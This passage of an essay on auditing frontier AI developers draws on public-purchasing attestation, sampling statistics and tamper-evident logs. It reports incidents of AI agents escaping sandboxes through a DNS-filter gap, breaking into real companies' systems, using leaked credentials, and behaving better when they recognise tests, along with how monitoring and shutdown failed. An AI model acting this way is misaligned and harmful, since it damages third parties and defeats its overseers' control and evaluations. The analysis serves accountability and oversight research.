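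On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these events from the appeals court's opinion. In a separate case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a wider ban, in which the government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work.

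The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that kept control over how the military used its product. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and said this made him wonder whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode reflected a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a company is free to decline the government's business, but that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

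This argument is serious, because elected officials and the law should normally decide what a country's armed forces may do, and soldiers need to know that their tools will work. But it is a better reason to buy from another supplier than to declare this one a security risk. Anthropic had stated its limits in the contract, and the Pentagon knew about them.

Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". In its later petition, it argued that the government's reading of the law gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives. It also argued that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

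The courts have reached different results because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court, which called the government's record "slim", set aside the designation under the narrower law. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour with each new version, and that the military can't keep using an old one for ever.

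Judge Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the September ruling leaves the designation in place.

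If the Pentagon attested that a model met all its requirements, a reader might take this as evidence of safety, even though one requirement was that the supplier drop its limits on autonomous weapons. The purchaser therefore has to include its standard in the attestation, and the reader has to check whether that standard requires more protection or less.

The dispute could also make suppliers less candid. GSA wants contractors to report changes that weaken a model's guardrails, while the Pentagon cited Anthropic's power to change guardrails as evidence of a risk. Any developer that runs its own model has this power, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to describe its controls as vaguely as the contract allows. GSA originally proposed a licence to use contractors' AI "for any lawful Government purpose" but dropped it in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract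 Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

A government can reduce this problem by having an office that doesn't use the product judge suppliers' safety statements. That office could tell a general that a model's safeguards are weak, or that a supplier's limits are reasonable, and none of its own operations would depend on the answer.

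## How many records to examine, and what a clean result proves

An auditor who reads only some of a developer's records can miss every breach through bad luck. CEN/CENELEC worked out the odds for purchasing contracts in Annex B of the European attestation standard. If a share c of the files conforms to the rules and the attestor draws n of them at random, the chance that all of them are clean is c multiplied by itself n times, or cⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

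1 − cⁿ

Suppose 70% of a water company's contracts conform and the attestor draws three. The chance that all three are clean is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so the attestor finds a fault the other 65.7% of the time. The table gives this and other figures from the annex.

| Contracts examined | 50% conform | 70% conform | 80% conform | 90% conform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 87.5% | 65.7% | 48.8% | 27.1% |
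| 5 | 96.9% | 83.2% | 67.2% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 89.3% | 65.1% |

Examining three contracts per category, the standard's minimum, would usually catch a purchaser that broke the rules in half its contracts, but would usually miss one that broke them in a tenth. CEN/CENELEC meant the annex for systematic faults, which come from the procedure itself. If a purchaser's manual tells staff to send award notices after three months instead of two, almost every file will show the fault, so three files are enough to find it. A sample that small would usually miss a manager who gives one contract in ten to a friend.

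To use the annex, the attestor also has to estimate what share of the files conforms, which is what the examination is meant to find out. It would be better to decide what fault rate is unacceptable, then choose a sample large enough to detect it.

### Rare faults need large samples

CEN/CENELEC's table covers at most ten contracts, and the highest conformity rate it lists below 100% is 90%. AI safety needs a stricter test. If a developer skipped its biological weapons tests for one model in ten, few people would say that it followed its safety framework. The next table shows how many files an auditor must draw for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

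| Share of files that conform | Files needed |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

These are the smallest values of n for which cⁿ is no more than 5%. Dividing three by the fault rate gives almost the same answer. According to *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the total number of files has virtually no effect on the sample size needed unless there are very few files. A random sample of 299 is about as informative for ten million files as for ten thousand.

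PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a fault rate of 5% and finds no faults in 60 items. If the true rate were 5%, only 4.6% of such samples would be free of faults, so the auditor may reasonably conclude that the true rate is lower. If the auditor finds two faults, the sample rate is 3.3%, which is still below 5%. However, a company with a true rate of 5% would produce two faults or fewer in 42% of such samples, and PCAOB says the auditor may then conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high.

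Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' written reasoning, affecting about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. A random check of three episodes would have had a 22% chance of finding the fault, and a check of 100 would have had a more than 99.9% chance. An earlier fault affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, according to Redwood Research. A random check of 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of finding that one, and an auditor would have needed about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Redwood suggests aiming some checks at the end of training, where the earlier fault was concentrated and a few bad episodes may have more influence.

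In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which its models practise and earn rewards, for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Some of these were just broken tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often Anthropic broke its promises. But if the rate was exactly 10%, an auditor who checked three environments at random would have had a 73% chance of finding nothing wrong.

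### When to check everything

Suppose a developer made 12 release decisions last year and skipped the required committee meeting for one of them. An auditor who reads the records of three decisions, chosen at random, has a 25% chance of finding the breach, and one who reads six has a 50% chance. Even an auditor who reads 11 has a one-in-twelve chance of missing it. The auditor should therefore read all 12, which might take a few days.

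The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, gives three situations in which an auditor might examine every item. The first is when there are only a few valuable items, much like the release decisions. The second is when there is a serious risk and other methods don't provide enough evidence. The third is when software can carry out the check on every item. Financial auditors already do this in some cases, according to *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) from the SEC, the American securities regulator.

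AI developers have far more records than most companies, and the worst events in them can be extremely rare. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during tests. While assembling files for METR, its staff then came across a set of transcripts that the first review had missed, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them for a second stage of review.

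Suppose four of those 481 million transcripts recorded a break-in. An auditor choosing at random would have to read about 254 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Only software can read that many. At a minute each, one person would need about 77 working years to read even the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

Checking every record removes the risk that a sample misses a fault, but the checker can still fail to recognise one. If the software has a 90% chance of recognising each of the four break-ins, independently of the others, it will almost certainly find at least one but has only a 66% chance of finding all four. An auditor could therefore rely on it to show that break-ins had happened, but should be much more careful about signing a statement that there were no others.

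Human reviewers have the same problem. In the most serious of the first three cases, Claude took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data, according to Fortune (2026). The company happened to have the same name as the exercise's fictional target. A reviewer who believed the test machines were offline could have read the whole transcript and thought Claude was doing what it had been asked to do.

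### How much a clean sample should change a reader's mind

A customer's estimate of how likely a particular developer is to keep its promises depends partly on what the customer believed beforehand. Suppose 80 of 100 developers conform fully, and the other 20 conform in 70% of their files. If all 100 sign their own declarations of compliance, the chance that a given developer conforms fully stays at 80%.

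Suppose an auditor draws three random files from each developer. All 80 conforming developers have clean samples. About seven of the other 20 also do, since each has a 34.3% chance of a clean sample. So 80 of the 87 developers with clean samples conform, or 92%, compared with 80% of all developers. With ten files per developer, fewer than one of the 20 has a clean sample on average, and 99% of those with clean samples conform.

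These numbers are too high if some breaches leave no trace in the files. For example, staff might skip a test and record it as done. The table compares two ways this could happen.

| Evidence | Every breach shows in the files | Half of each developer's breaches leave no trace | Half of the non-conforming developers hide every breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attestation only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
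| Clean sample of three | 92% | 87% | 86% |
| Clean sample of ten | 99% | 95% | 89% |

If half of each developer's breaches leave no trace, the auditor can compensate with a larger sample, because every non-conforming developer still has some visible faults. A larger sample doesn't help if ten developers hide all their breaches. Those ten would pass even if the auditor read every file, so the share of passing developers that conform can't exceed 80 in 90, or 89%. The PCAOB makes the same point about financial audits, saying that more of the same type of evidence can't compensate for its poor quality.

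The result also depends on how often non-conforming developers commit breaches. If 95% of their files conform, a clean sample of ten raises the probability that a developer conforms only from 80% to 87%, even if examiners detect every breach in the files they check. Reaching 99% would take a clean sample of about 60.

The reader also has to know that the sample was clean before the company corrected anything. If every purchaser could get a European certificate by making corrections, the reader would learn nothing from the certificate about the purchaser's earlier conduct, and the figure would stay at 80%.

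### When the company helps choose the files

Sampling calculations assume that the auditor chooses files at random, that each file drawn is independent of the last, that no file has been falsified, and that the auditor recognises any fault in the files drawn. A company that helps choose the sample can make the first two assumptions false without falsifying anything.

Suppose 30% of a developer's files contain faults and its staff know which ones. An auditor who draws ten files at random has a 97% chance of finding a fault, but if the staff pick the ten, the chance can fall to zero. The PCAOB says every item should have an opportunity to be selected.

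An auditor may also have good reason to pick files deliberately, such as those for a model that a developer released two days before a rival's launch. This can be an excellent way to find a breach, but under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor can't project results from hand-picked files to the rest. If the rushed release was clean, other releases probably were too, but the auditor can't calculate how likely that is. The auditor should examine the suspicious files first and then draw a random sample from the others.

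Faults often cluster. A passage quoted in a reader's comment on Redwood Research's article says that the fault affecting 8% of episodes was confined to graphical computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. An auditor who drew 100 episodes from all of training would still almost certainly have found it, but one whom the company sent to the programming team might have read thousands without finding it.

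Suppose a company's ten teams each keep the same number of files, and one team breaks the rule in every file while the others always follow it, so 90% of all files conform. An examiner who draws ten files at random from across the company has a 65% chance of finding a violation. The chance is only 10% if all ten files come from one randomly chosen team, because a team's files either all conform or all break the rule. If the company chooses the team, the chance may be zero.

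A company can also influence the sample by claiming that files are missing. If it can offer a replacement each time, it can replace every bad file. The PCAOB says auditors testing whether a company follows its procedures should ordinarily count a file they can't check as a fault. The Australian standards board AUASB requires this if no suitable alternative check is possible. Some honest companies with messy filing will look worse than they are, but they can avoid this by keeping their records in order.

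A developer may also admit a breach but call it a one-off. AUASB lets an auditor accept this explanation only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work has made the auditor highly certain that the fault doesn't affect the other files. Without this rule, a developer could dismiss each breach as a one-off.

An auditor can prevent much of this by having the developer send a complete list of its files, with a hash of each, before anyone draws the sample. The auditor then picks files from the list at random and asks for them at short notice. The developer can't predict which files the auditor will pick, and a file changed later will no longer match its hash.

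### When the company writes the log

A random sample of a log can't reveal something that nobody recorded. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that ships goods without recording the sales. An auditor who samples the recorded sales will never find the missing ones, but one who starts from the shipping documents can check whether each delivery has a matching recorded sale.

An auditor at a frontier developer can do the same by starting with the models on the developer's servers, including those that only staff use, and looking for an approval for each one. OpenAI applies the risk assessments in its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. An auditor at OpenAI needs to see the internal models it left out to judge whether it was right to exclude them.

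Records of computing use can help too, but the developer usually keeps those as well. Brundage and colleagues warn that accounting for computing use is technically difficult, and that auditors will probably have to take the company's word for it in less thorough audits. A bill from an outside cloud provider would be better evidence, because the developer can't easily change the provider's copy.

The scope of a search matters just as much when a developer reports its own result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, but limits this finding to evaluations that ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling. This limit matters because the first three known break-ins followed a mistake by an outside testing partner. A reader who remembers only "no model broke out" would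 think the finding covers far more than it does.

Altered records are harder to deal with than missing ones. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they have to do more work if something suggests that a document isn't genuine. They also have to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. In general, the PCAOB considers evidence more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable outsider, is obtained directly by the auditor, or is an original document.

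A newer rule covers electronic information that a company received from someone else and gave to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and either test whether the company modified it or test the company's controls over it. According to the SEC notice, the rule was to apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. In AI, a laboratory might test a model's knowledge of pathogens and email the results to the developer. The auditor should ask the laboratory directly for a copy, because an employee of the developer could have deleted an alarming result before forwarding the file.

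These standards apply to company accounts. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted audit criteria that were detailed enough. Only AAL-4, their highest level, would require logs that reveal tampering. A simpler version for a few important records should be possible much sooner. Each entry in a release log could include the hash of the previous entry, and the developer could send the latest hash to the auditor every evening. If somebody later changed an entry, the hashes from that point on would no longer match the auditor's copies.

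This would prevent a developer from secretly rewriting old entries, but an employee could still enter a false approval or fail to record a release.

### Which developer records to sample

Evaluation runs, access logs, approvals and incident reports need different checks, mainly because a developer may have a dozen records of one kind and millions of another.

| Record | How to check it | How to look for missing entries |
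| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation runs | Draw a random sample and repeat some of the tests | Compare the list with computing use, including abandoned runs |
| Access logs | Have software compare every request with the list of permitted accounts | Compare the number of requests with the servers' own traffic counts |
| Release approvals | Read them all | Start from the models in use and find the approval for each |
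| Incident reports | Read them all | Search security alerts, customer complaints and model transcripts for unreported incidents |

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors at AAL-2 repeat a sample of the developer's evaluation runs to confirm that staff carried them out as described. The list from which auditors draw the sample has to include every run. If a developer tested a model five times and filed only the most reassuring result, the auditor could repeat that test and never learn about the other four.

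Sampling is unsuitable for access logs when a single request would break the promise. Suppose a model receives 5,000 requests during Anthropic's 14-day wait and one comes from an engineer who isn't on the safety-testing list. A random sample of 300 would include that request only 6% of the time. Software could check all 5,000 against the list almost instantly if the auditor also has a record of who was on it each day.

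For approvals, the auditor should compare the time of the signature with the time the servers made the model available. Minutes can be backdated, so a document dated Tuesday doesn't prove that a committee approved a Wednesday release before it happened. Calendar entries and emails can help establish when the committee met.

Incident reports are the hardest records to check for completeness, since the people affected may not know about the incident. Better records of routine precautions would help. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic's outside testing partners must now verify before every evaluation that the test is isolated. If they record each check, an auditor can look for evaluations with no recorded check, and can repeat a few checks to see whether the machines were offline.

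Sampling is of little use for testing a safeguard that leaves no documents, such as a safety chief's power to stop a release. If the files contain no refusals, every model may have been safe, or the safety chief may have been afraid to object. The auditor has to interview people to find out which, but the PCAOB doesn't accept interviews alone as sufficient evidence that a control works.

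## Where model safety departs from purchasing compliance

Public purchasing suits attestation better than most subjects do. The European scheme could largely rely on seven conditions, none of which fully holds at a frontier AI developer.

| Condition | At a water company | At a frontier developer | For AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settled rules | The law sets them and courts interpret them | The company writes the most detailed ones | Partly holds |
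| Conformity as the goal | The law wants a fairly run tender | The public wants a safe model | Fails |
| Complete files | Each purchase should leave a paper trail | Logs are huge, but the developer keeps them | Partly holds |
| Many similar acts | Contracts resemble one another | Test runs do, but major releases are few and different | Partly holds |
| A stable object | A past award doesn't change | Models and safeguards change within weeks | Fails |
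| An injured party who can sue | The losing bidder | Often nobody who knows about the harm | Fails |
| Harm that somebody can undo or compensate | A new tender, or damages | Possible for a wrong answer, impossible for a pandemic | Partly holds |

An auditor can deal with company-written rules by specifying the exact version and wording, and with incomplete files and rare decisions by choosing what to read in full. Better auditing helps a reader much less if a clean record doesn't mean the model is safe, if the model changes next week, or if nobody notices the damage.

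### A correct procedure and a dangerous model

The European Commission hoped that open competition would bring better quality or lower prices, but a utility owed its bidders only a fair procedure. A safety framework, by contrast, is only a means of keeping models safe. Staff can run every test and the committee can read every result, but the model can still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. The decision rules also leave room for bad judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's leaders could therefore overrule their own safety experts and still follow the procedure, as long as they judged the remaining risk low enough, whereas a water company that overruled its published award criteria would have broken the law.

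Conformity is still some evidence of safety. Suppose developers release 100 models, five of them dangerous. They followed their frameworks for 90 releases, including three of the dangerous ones, and broke them for the other ten, including the other two. An attestation of conformity then lowers a customer's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 3.3%. A framework with better tests would lower it further, and one with useless tests wouldn't lower it at all, although the attestation would read the same in each case.

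A committee that never meets commits a more serious breach than one that files its minutes two days late. An attestor should therefore describe each breach and its likely consequences, since a count of breaches could make a careful company that often files late look worse than a reckless one.

### What safety tests can establish

Tests are good at showing that a model can do something. When OpenAI decided that its model Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, the company meant that a suitably equipped Astra could, without step-by-step human direction, find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. One clear demonstration is strong evidence for such a claim.

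It is much harder to show that a model can't do something. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that many developers therefore promise to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their abilities. Developers also can't test for capabilities they haven't imagined. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper that OpenAI published, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

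Short tests can miss faults that appear in long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model the company had trained to work for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It explained that persistent models have more opportunities to do something unwanted. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of taking a forbidden action at each step, the chance of at least one such action is 0.2% in a 20-step test and 39% in a 5,000-step task.

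According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), safeguards against misuse have improved but remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks. An auditor who reports that a filter withstood attacks should also say how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried.

A model may behave differently because it is being tested, a further problem with no equivalent in purchasing, where examining a contract file doesn't change its contents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that their models sometimes recognise tests and that this can make them behave better. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks. If it never recognises the test, an evaluator who runs 300 realistic trials has a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If it recognises 90% of the trials and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 30 can reveal a violation, and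 the chance falls to 26%. If it recognises every trial, running more won't reveal a violation.

Evaluators can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but Fortune (2026) notes that research, including Anthropic's, has found this reasoning an unreliable guide to a model's real goals. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real setting for a test. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Claude attacked real companies under instructions stating that it was in a simulation.

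An evaluator can honestly attest that a named version of a model, with named tools, did or didn't do certain things in certain trials. Any claim about how the model will behave in actual use is a prediction, and its strength depends on how closely the trials resembled that use.

### When the object changes after the examination

An attestor who examined a pumping-station contract in 1998 would have found the same award decision in 2001, whereas OpenAI's models and safeguards changed repeatedly within five months in 2026.

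| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Early July | During a security test, an OpenAI research model got past its controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 7 August | OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capability and added monitoring |
| 18 August | It announced stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a two-week pause in some training |
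| 1 September | It decided that Astra had reached the critical level |
| 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access during training |
| 23 October | News emerged that OpenAI would no longer allow frontier models internet access during training |
| 18 November | It published its safeguards for each stage from training to release |

A European-style certificate issued on 1 July 2026 would have remained usable until July 2029, but it would have contained no information about any item in this table.

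OpenAI had just strengthened the controls that failed in the September incident. An AI agent working on a search task should have seen only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

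A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that staff were to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. On these figures, the run seems to have continued for about two hours past that limit.

OpenAI admitted that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The case also assumed, correctly, that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. An auditor who visited on 19 September could have truthfully confirmed that OpenAI had network filters, a monitoring system and a written 30-minute rule. A reader who concluded from this that staff would promptly stop an escaping model would have been wrong the next day.

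Nothing material needed to change between those two days, because the gap may have existed for weeks before the agent found it. A certificate can therefore mislead either because the company changes something after the examination or because somebody later discovers a fault that the examiner missed. A rule that deals with later changes won't necessarily deal with missed faults.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI also abandoned the affected training run and planned to start again. The pause was its second in two months. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.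 Campbell (2026) covered the further restriction in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a new central system that now stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Output also stops if the central system fails. This safeguard is unusually well suited to attestation, because an auditor could choose 20 running jobs at random, order each to stop and time the results. The certificate would then be based on how the safeguard performed rather than on a written rule about what staff should do.

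### Risk that begins before release

A purchasing breach harms a bidder when the purchaser awards the contract, but an AI model can cause harm before its public release or without ever being released. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so an attestation tied to releases wouldn't have covered it. A Meta model still in development also broke into an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

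OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the model works in isolation, often without the final safety training, and performs huge numbers of actions that nobody reads one by one. Research can also involve larger deployments than customers normally use, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

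In the next stage, employees use the model for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and the systems the model runs on. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can now directly affect the company's operations. Customers get access only in the third stage. The model has to pass a safety review each time before moving to the next stage.

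These reviews give an attestor two dates to work with before release. The review before staff use is probably more important, because a model that can edit source code and infrastructure could weaken the safeguards that later tests rely on. OpenAI's framework already requires safeguards during development for a model at the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Internal use also produces evidence. The failures of the long-running model in July came to light because employees were using it. An attestor therefore cannot get complete evidence before anybody uses a model. A small, closely monitored trial, with a date by which the company must stop or justify continuing, seems a reasonable compromise. OpenAI also replays records of real work in its programming assistant, Codex, to see how a new model behaves. Such replays should be harder for a model to recognise as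 tests, and they do not put live systems at risk.

### Nobody in the losing bidder's place

A company that loses a bid to supply pumps to a water company knows that it lost, has a legal right to challenge the decision, and has an incentive to do so because it hopes to win the contract. People harmed by an AI developer may lack the knowledge, the legal right and the incentive to bring a challenge.

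People affected by an AI agent's actions may not know about them. TechSpot notes that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian health statistics portal in June 2026, but the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any individual patient's records. OpenAI also confirmed that agents had used developer keys they found online to obtain data from the US Census Bureau, and the owners of those keys might never have noticed.

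The harm from a faulty model may also be spread across too many people for any one of them to sue. A pump manufacturer with €200,000 at stake can afford a lawyer. If a model costs ten million people €3 each, the total harm is 150 times as great, but no single victim has a reason to sue unless the law makes it easy to combine their claims. Before a dangerous model is released, the people it might harm have no more reason to object than anyone else.

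Public purchasing had this problem too when a purchaser awarded a contract in secret. The European Commission had no figures on how often that happened, and it saw a "random nature" in the lawsuits because a rival could sue only after finding out about the contract. An AI developer's internal conduct is much more like a secret contract than an advertised one, so somebody else has to watch it.

#### Employees

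Employees could challenge false claims of compliance, as losing bidders do, but they have much less to gain. A manufacturer that wins its case may get a contract, while an engineer who reports an employer may lose a job, friends and the value of any shares in the company. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation only against employees who work on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who works on reducing training costs and happens to see a false log entry might not be protected. Protection should depend on what an employee knows, regardless of job title.

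Companies can make reporting easier without waiting for the law. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. A worried engineer can fill in an ordinary form, which takes less courage than calling a journalist. But the group's members still work for OpenAI. Employees should also be able to go to the outside auditor in confidence, and the auditor should report how many did so.

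In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocol covers discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. An assessor who works inside the company is much more likely to hear an employee mention a problem than one who only receives documents.

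#### Incident duties and regulators

Under a legal duty to report incidents, the developer's own report takes the place of a victim's complaint. This works only if the developer looks for incidents. Anthropic took months to find that its models had broken into three organisations, and a 15-day reporting deadline doesn't help when nobody has discovered the incident. The law must therefore also require developers to search for incidents, with a minimum standard for which records they examine and how often.

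Incident counts are also difficult to interpret. The European Commission warned that a country might have few purchasing lawsuits because its purchasers were honest or because bidders found its courts useless. A developer that reports no incidents may likewise have good safeguards or poor monitoring. Readers need to know how many records the developer searched before they credit it for a low count.

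Regulators can act when no victim comes forward, but they need a power that is practical to use. In purchasing, the Commission could intervene before a contract was signed if it found a "clear and manifest" breach. It had not done so since the early 1990s, partly because it was hard to gather convincing evidence in time from the complainant's documents alone. A second mechanism let bidders ask for conciliation, but it went unused. It didn't suspend the purchase, so the purchaser could sign the contract while the parties were still talking.

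### When compensation comes too late

Some AI harms resemble purchasing harms in that they can be corrected. If a benefits office's chatbot tells a tenant the wrong income limit, the office can reconsider the claim and pay what it owes. Other harms are permanent, because nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, and no court can bring back people killed by a pathogen. OpenAI's governance framework defines systemic risk in terms of a single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

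The threat of damages can still make a developer more careful beforehand, but only up to what it can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $5 billion and a serious accident would cost the public $50 billion. A safeguard costing $10 million a year would cut the annual chance of that accident from 0.1% to 0.05%. This would save the public an average of $25 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so the safeguard would save it an average of only $2.5 million a year and would not be worth buying on purely financial grounds. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

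Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. If the developer had to carry $20 billion of cover, and the insurer reduced the premium to match the lower risk, the safeguard would save $10 million in premiums on top of the $2.5 million, so the developer would buy it. The insurer would also want evidence that the safeguard worked, which would create a paying customer for honest audits. But the 0.1% would be hard to estimate. Insurers estimate the risk of house fires from many past fires, and for an AI catastrophe they would have to rely on expert guesses. They might refuse to offer the cover, or charge every developer the same, which would not reward anyone for being careful.

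Liability and insurance are more promising for frequent, moderate harms than for the worst ones. When the damage can't be repaired, the check has to come before the decision, as with the standstill period in public purchasing.

### The case for a closer resemblance

These differences are easy to overstate. Inspectors would have to cover only a few frontier developers, not thousands of utilities. The fifteen older EU countries published about 106,000 calls for tender in 2002, too many for any authority to watch. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI, and placing ten full-time inspectors at each would take 60 people, the size of a small public office, although finding enough qualified people would be hard.

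Developers also keep far better records than purchasers did. OpenAI could reconstruct the September escape almost minute by minute. A water company could hardly have established when its purchasing manager decided to favour a friend, because no machine recorded the decision. Complete logs let an auditor answer questions that would have been almost impossible to answer from paper files, but they don't show that the right people took them seriously.

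Certificates could go out of date before AI too, as bidders had told the European Commission. A utility could have hired a dishonest manager the morning after its examination. On this view, AI only shortens a certificate's useful life from perhaps a year to a few weeks, so examinations should be more frequent.

The first two points are strong reasons to expect more from AI audits than anyone got from purchasing attestation. The third is weaker. A purchaser's past conduct was a reasonable guide to its future conduct, since the same staff went on buying similar pumps under similar rules. A new model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so more frequent examination helps only if the examiners also revise the questions.

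### Repairing the certificate

Several changes to the certificate could make up for some of the missing conditions. Two events from 2026 provide a test: OpenAI's decision that Astra had reached the critical level, and the gap that let a model reach the internet in September.

| Repair | Astra's new classification | The September gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry after six months | Too slow | Too slow |
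| Expiry on material change | Works if a new risk level counts as a change | Doesn't help, since nobody knew about the gap |
| Continuous checks | Help only if the capability tests also continue | Caught it within 15 minutes but didn't stop it |
| Published exceptions | Could warn that the assessment was unfinished | Can't list an unknown gap |
| Power to withdraw | Lets the auditor suspend outdated claims | Lets the auditor suspend the containment claim once informed |
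| Hold before release | Gives time to add safeguards | Doesn't help, since the model was still in training |

No single repair passes both tests completely. A certificate would need several of them together.

#### Expiry and continuous checks

OpenAI's reports under European rules already have a form of expiry on change. According to Blockport, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, and must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The weakness is that the developer decides whether the risk has increased. A certificate should list in advance the events that would make it expire, such as a new training run, access to a new tool, a weaker filter, a higher risk level or an incident. The auditor can then check whether one occurred without debating whether it was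 "material".

If every small change cancelled the whole certificate, the company would rarely have a valid one. The attestor should therefore certify each claim separately. A new version of a model would then invalidate the claim about its test results, but not the claim that the safety committee can stop a release.

Continuous checks are more expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough investigators. The developer is still monitoring itself, however. For an outside attestation, the auditor should receive the alerts directly and occasionally plant a harmless breach to see whether staff respond in time.

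#### Exceptions and withdrawal

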